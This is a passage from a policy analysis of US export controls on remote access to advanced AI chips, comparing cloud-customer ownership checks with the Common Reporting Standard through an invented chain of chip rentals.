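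Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance* defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. A cloud provider would therefore have had to name Clara as well as Ana and Bernd if her veto over Larkfield's investments amounted to substantial control.

Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes Rule On IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* describes what each provider would have had to do:

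1. Write down an identification programme and follow it.
2. Find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners are American. If they all are, the check ends.
3. Otherwise, collect names, addresses, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses the customer connects from.
4. Verify these details, with documents or in other ways.
5. If doubts remain, follow the programme's rules on when to refuse the account, restrict it, watch it more closely or close it.
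6. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Under the proposed rules, a provider could have dealt with foreign resellers only if they ran their own identification programmes, according to JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*. If the Commerce Department asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have had ten days to send it. But the programme describes procedures, so the names of the reseller's customers would have stayed in the reseller's files.

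Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. That requirement rested on Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Chips that Chinese companies may buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers chips exported to China itself under licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will have access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The buyer in China must screen its own customers, including those who would rent the chips over a network.

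The buyer therefore supplies the evidence about its own customers, just as Brockman's companies were responsible for reporting their owner. The exporter can check the buyer's procedures but probably cannot see who logs in.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS said in an advisory opinion in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore restricts the supply of chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.

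"Chinese" is shorthand here for all the companies the rule covers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips concerned. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this limit into equivalent hardware.

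| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit is low for companies that train AI models. Tencent's reported 15,000 B200 chips in Japan total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let each customer buy more than twice the limit every year without a licence.

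The rule deals with resellers in three ways. First, it covers access that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Second, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, which must cover whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the listed countries. Third, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

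Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as one that "looks through the direct customer", wording a CRS lawyer would recognise.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that serves only Malaysian customers later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 by my calculation.

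An exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products or content, such as a shopping site's recommendations, if the parties report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese social media company could therefore keep renting chips to choose which videos to show, but it could not use them to generate videos. The exception depends on what the customer runs, and cloud providers generally say they do not look at that.

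New chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent them, because BIS thinks smuggling is a particular risk there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with different exceptions. In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but suppliers must then report every month on the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. These reports are the closest equivalent in the American rules to the annual CRS report. However, they cover the supply of hardware, so a company that rents time on the chips may not appear in them.

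### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS also claims that part of the restriction is old. Since 2023, exporting advanced chips "for" a Chinese company has required a licence, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS now says this always covered chips for a data centre in which a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute, and it tells companies that broke the requirement to come forward. If BIS is right, some of the openly reported rentals in South-East Asia may have involved unlawful exports, although the industry appears to have assumed the exports were lawful.

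This reading doesn't directly contradict the 2009 opinion, which was about the service of renting, not the purpose for which someone ships a chip. But if BIS had read its 2023 rule this way at the time, it is hard to see why it let the rentals grow for three years without saying so.

In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bill's definition of remote access includes a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network such as the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January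 2026. It then went to the Senate banking committee, which already had a companion bill, Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from two Republicans and two Democrats.

WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law. The bill will lapse unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could then point out that BIS asked for this power and did not get it. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and can still change it.

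### Three versions of an ownership test

The November rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS applies the same idea to chip sales. In May 2026 it confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs one, as its parent does.

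The affiliates rule instead uses a percentage. It would extend the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain other blacklisted parties, to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025. That November, after a trade agreement with China, it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, again to match the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the rule itself has not changed, so it will return automatically if BIS does nothing.

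National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how it counts. The method differs from the CRS in two ways:

- **It adds stakes together.** If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 20%, the firm is covered. A bank applying the CRS normally looks at each owner separately, which is why Clara and Daichi, with 25% of Larkfield between them, both went unreported.
- **It works down a chain one company at a time.** Suppose a listed company owns half of a Dutch holding company, which owns half of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives 25%. But the Dutch company is covered because of its listed owner, and the Singapore firm is covered because of the Dutch company.

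The rule is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that appoints a firm's whole board but owns 40% of its shares does not trigger it, though an exporter would have good reason to ask more questions.

Private companies have adopted similar tests. In 2025, Anthropic, an American AI developer, imposed sales restrictions on majority Chinese-owned customers, wherever they were located. A company that sells access to models can apply such a test to its direct customers, but it has the same difficulty as a chip provider if someone resells the access.

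### One chain of rentals and six tests

Pelican, an invented provider with a data centre in Malaysia, has 20,000 H100 chips. It rents 4,000 of them to Merrow, a reseller in Japan. Merrow rents all 4,000 to Kestrel, a company in Singapore. Two founders who live in Singapore each own 35% of Kestrel. Lantern, a company in Shenzhen that is on the Entity List, owns the remaining 30%. Lantern's engineers plan and run all the work on the chips.

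The 4,000 chips total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit. The table shows what Pelican would learn by applying each test to Merrow, its own customer, and then to Kestrel.

| Test | Applied to Merrow | Applied to Kestrel | Does it find Lantern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Japan | Singapore | No |
| Owners of 25% or more | Merrow's owners | The two founders and Lantern | Yes, if companies count as owners |
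| Blacklisted owners with 50% or more in total | None | Lantern has only 30% | No |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Outside the listed countries | No parent in China | No |
| Main user of the data centre (more than 50%) | 20% of the chips | 20% of the chips | No |
| Actual use | Merrow runs nothing | Lantern's engineers run everything | Yes |

If Pelican looks no further than Merrow, the only test that identifies Lantern is one of actual use, because it requires tracing the work to whoever is doing it. The percentage matters less than whether anyone applies it to the right company.

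Lantern's 30% stake in Kestrel is above the 25% threshold, but the 2024 proposal requires providers to identify individuals, and Lantern is a company. Suppose Lantern's founder owns 60% of Lantern. His indirect stake in Kestrel is 18% if the provider multiplies the two stakes, and 30% if it counts the votes he controls through Lantern. The proposal's phrase "owns or controls" could support the second method. If Lantern had thousands of small shareholders and nobody in control, there might be no individual to name, and a provider that recorded only individuals could leave Lantern out.

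The main-user test depends on facts unrelated to Lantern, such as the size of the data centre. If Pelican's data centre had 6,000 chips, the same rental would be two thirds of it, and Pelican would identify Lantern under the test once it knew who was running the work. Nvidia's reported 51% limit for its cloud partners, which Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* also describes, would keep a provider from failing such a test. It would not stop Lantern from renting in a data centre of 20,000 chips.

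If Lantern owned 60% of Kestrel instead of 30%, both the 50% test and the ultimate-parent test would identify Lantern. If Lantern owned none of Kestrel and only paid to use its account, no ownership test would identify Lantern, and Pelican would not have the clue that the 30% stake gives it in the original example.

An ownership test can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose Lantern owned 60% of Kestrel, but Kestrel's own staff used the chips for weather forecasts that Lantern never saw. The ownership tests would still treat the rental as Lantern's, so Pelican would need a licence for it. That may be a sensible precaution, since an owner can usually get what it wants from its subsidiary.

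The November rule combines two of the tests. A licence is required if the access is "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. Kestrel does not fit that description, but Lantern does, and it gets the access through two intermediaries. So the rental is covered if someone in the chain knows that the access is for Lantern. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Lantern's 30% alone would probably not prove anything, but it should prompt Pelican to ask who is running the work.

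Suppose Kestrel's engineers trained a model on the chips and then handed it to Lantern. Nobody from Lantern would log in, so a check of the users' names and employers would find only Kestrel's staff. The rule covers this case too, because it applies to access that customers use to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) frames the question for companies as who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits. This resembles the Tax Justice Network's distinction between the clerk who signs a trust deed and the person who supplies the money. The evidence would be in a contract between Kestrel and Lantern, which Pelican has no obvious way to see.

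### When the customer is a registered reseller

A rule for compute would recreate the Common Reporting Standard's gap around investment entities if it let a provider stop asking who the end user was once it knew its customer was a registered reseller. Pelican would check only that Merrow was registered, and would leave Merrow to identify Kestrel and Lantern.

The 2024 proposal went part of the way towards this. It would have required Merrow to have an identification programme and the provider to make sure that the programme existed, but the provider would have had no general duty beyond that to learn who Merrow's customers were. The proposal was weaker than the CRS in one respect, since a reseller would only have had to keep files, whereas an investment entity must report every year.

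The proposal was stronger than the Common Reporting Standard in another respect. Under the Standard, an investment entity's bank does not have to report the entity's owners. Under the proposal, a reseller was still a customer, so the provider would have had to identify the reseller's beneficial owners. If Lantern had owned Merrow and used the chips itself, the provider should have found the people behind Lantern. The method used in the Brockman case would have worked less well here, because calling oneself a reseller added duties without removing any.

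That advantage would disappear if a government exempted registered resellers to save work. The exemption could apply widely, because the proposal defines a foreign reseller as anyone who opens an account to provide the service to a third party "in whole or in part". A company that used 3,999 chips itself and rented out one would qualify. The CRS has the same problem when a portfolio manager has discretion over a single dollar.

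The November rule has no such exemption. The supplier has to look at the data centre's customers, and the data centre has to consider intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need much more information about their customers' customers than their existing contracts allow them to get.

But the evidence still comes from people with a reason to give the convenient answer. Kestrel tells Merrow who its users are, Merrow tells Pelican, Pelican tells the server maker, and the server maker keeps the paperwork for BIS. If Kestrel leaves the question blank, someone further up the chain has to deal with it, but if Kestrel lies, the other companies can honestly pass on false information. The CRS has the same weakness with false self-certifications.

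Each provider could improve on this by asking for proof instead of a description, much as PwC suggested to Luxembourg's banks. Pelican could ask for a list of Merrow's customers and check a few of them, for example by speaking to Kestrel's engineers. Merrow may fear that Pelican will use the list to take its customers, so an independent auditor might have to hold it.

The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. If Merrow rented its 4,000 chips in Texas and passed them on to Kestrel, the licence requirement would not apply. The CRS has a gap there too, because the United States never joined. The 2024 proposal would have helped in the Texas case, as it covered American providers and would have made them deal only with foreign resellers that checked their customers.

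### How compute differs from money

Someone who hides money in a company normally keeps some claim on it, through shares, a trust deed or an understanding with a nominee, and investigators can look for that claim. Lantern needs only passwords, not a claim on Kestrel, and it can stop using them when the work is finished. Ownership is therefore a much better guide to who benefits from a bank account than to who benefits from a cluster of chips.

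Timing also matters more for compute than for tax, because a tax authority can still collect years later. The estate of Robert Brockman, for example, is paying tax and penalties that go back at least to 2006. If BIS learns in 2028 that Lantern trained a model on Pelican's chips in 2027, it can punish the companies, but Lantern keeps the model. An annual report that arrives nine months after the end of the year would be of little use, so checks on compute have to come before or during the rental.

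A customer can also divide its work. BIS adds up the access at one data centre and across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. On WilmerHale's reading, it counts all the covered companies together. A hundred Chinese firms with eight H100s each in the same data centre would pass the limit, because together they would use 800 chips. Lantern would gain nothing by renting through several front companies at Pelican.

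Compute split across separate sites is harder to track. Suppose Lantern had 700 H100s at each of three data centres with different owners. Each site would have about 11 million TPP, just below the limit, and the total would be nearly three times the limit. Unless the sites were linked, no operator would need a licence, and each would see only its own part. Under the CRS, all the banks' reports on a person reach one tax office, which can add them up. No government receives the equivalent records for compute. Splitting chips across sites makes it harder to train a single large model, because training works best on chips with very fast connections to each other. Serving an existing model to many users is much easier to divide.

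Compute is easier to supervise than bank accounts in some ways. There are far fewer clusters of a thousand advanced chips than foreign bank accounts. Clusters also need buildings, power and cooling, so an owner can't move one abroad as quickly as a bank balance.

Providers also meter chip use, which gives them a check that banks don't have. Suppose Merrow had several customers and Pelican's meters showed 2.7 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but Merrow handed over a list of customers whose use added up to only 2 million. The missing 700,000 hours equal about 970 chips running all month, which is more than the limit for H100s, so Pelican would know to ask about them. This comparison would expose a customer Merrow left out, but not a false name, because Kestrel's hours would still add up.

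The CRS has no such check. When an investment entity leaves out its owner, nothing in the bank's records fails to add up.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Customers have ordinary reasons to keep their work private from a provider, such as an unreleased product or their own clients' data. Most of the tests above don't require the provider to see that work. Pelican can learn who owns Kestrel, who pays and who has accounts without looking at it. The 2024 proposal would also require providers to let third parties access the identity records only for lawful purposes.

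The objection is stronger against a test of actual use. To find out whether Kestrel is training a model for Lantern, or whether a recommendation system generates new content, someone may have to look at the work itself or at confidential contracts. Limiting such checks to large rentals where the ownership or payments already give reason for doubt would be reasonable. But the counting rule makes this difficult, because a data centre must also know the nationality of its small customers to add them up.

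The cost of identifying end users falls on firms with little experience of the work. Banks could rely on their anti-money-laundering files, but a company that rents chips by the hour may have little more than a customer's payment card and email address. A few questions about owners and users add little to the cost of a 4,000-chip lease, because the parties negotiate a contract anyway. But among thousands of small customers, some could cost more to check than they are worth. Exempting very small rentals would probably lose little, as long as the provider could tell when one customer was behind many of them.

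Some customers will look for a provider that asks fewer questions. The rule limits this better than a national law on cloud services could, because it applies worldwide and covers foreign-made chips that are subject to American controls. A data centre that refuses to answer questions may be unable to buy more chips. FATCA's withholding tax works similarly. The threat is weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants, but the operator is still liable if it rents them to a covered company without a licence.

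Customers could still move to data centres in the United States, which would at least bring them within reach of American agencies. They could also switch to Chinese chips, which the American rules on data centres do not cover, but they would lose some performance and add to demand for Chinese chip makers. It is difficult to estimate how many would do so, since most customers have had less than a month to react.

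Other governments have no duty to help. It is hard to find a proposed international AI agreement that sets out duties for resellers of compute, and copying the CRS would be difficult. The CRS works because Spain wants to know about Ana's account and Mauritius can expect similar records in return. Under the same rules, Malaysia would collect Lantern's name and send it to Lantern's home country, China, which has no evident reason to stop Lantern from renting the chips. The American government does want the record, but it would need to offer Malaysia something other than the same information about Malaysian companies.
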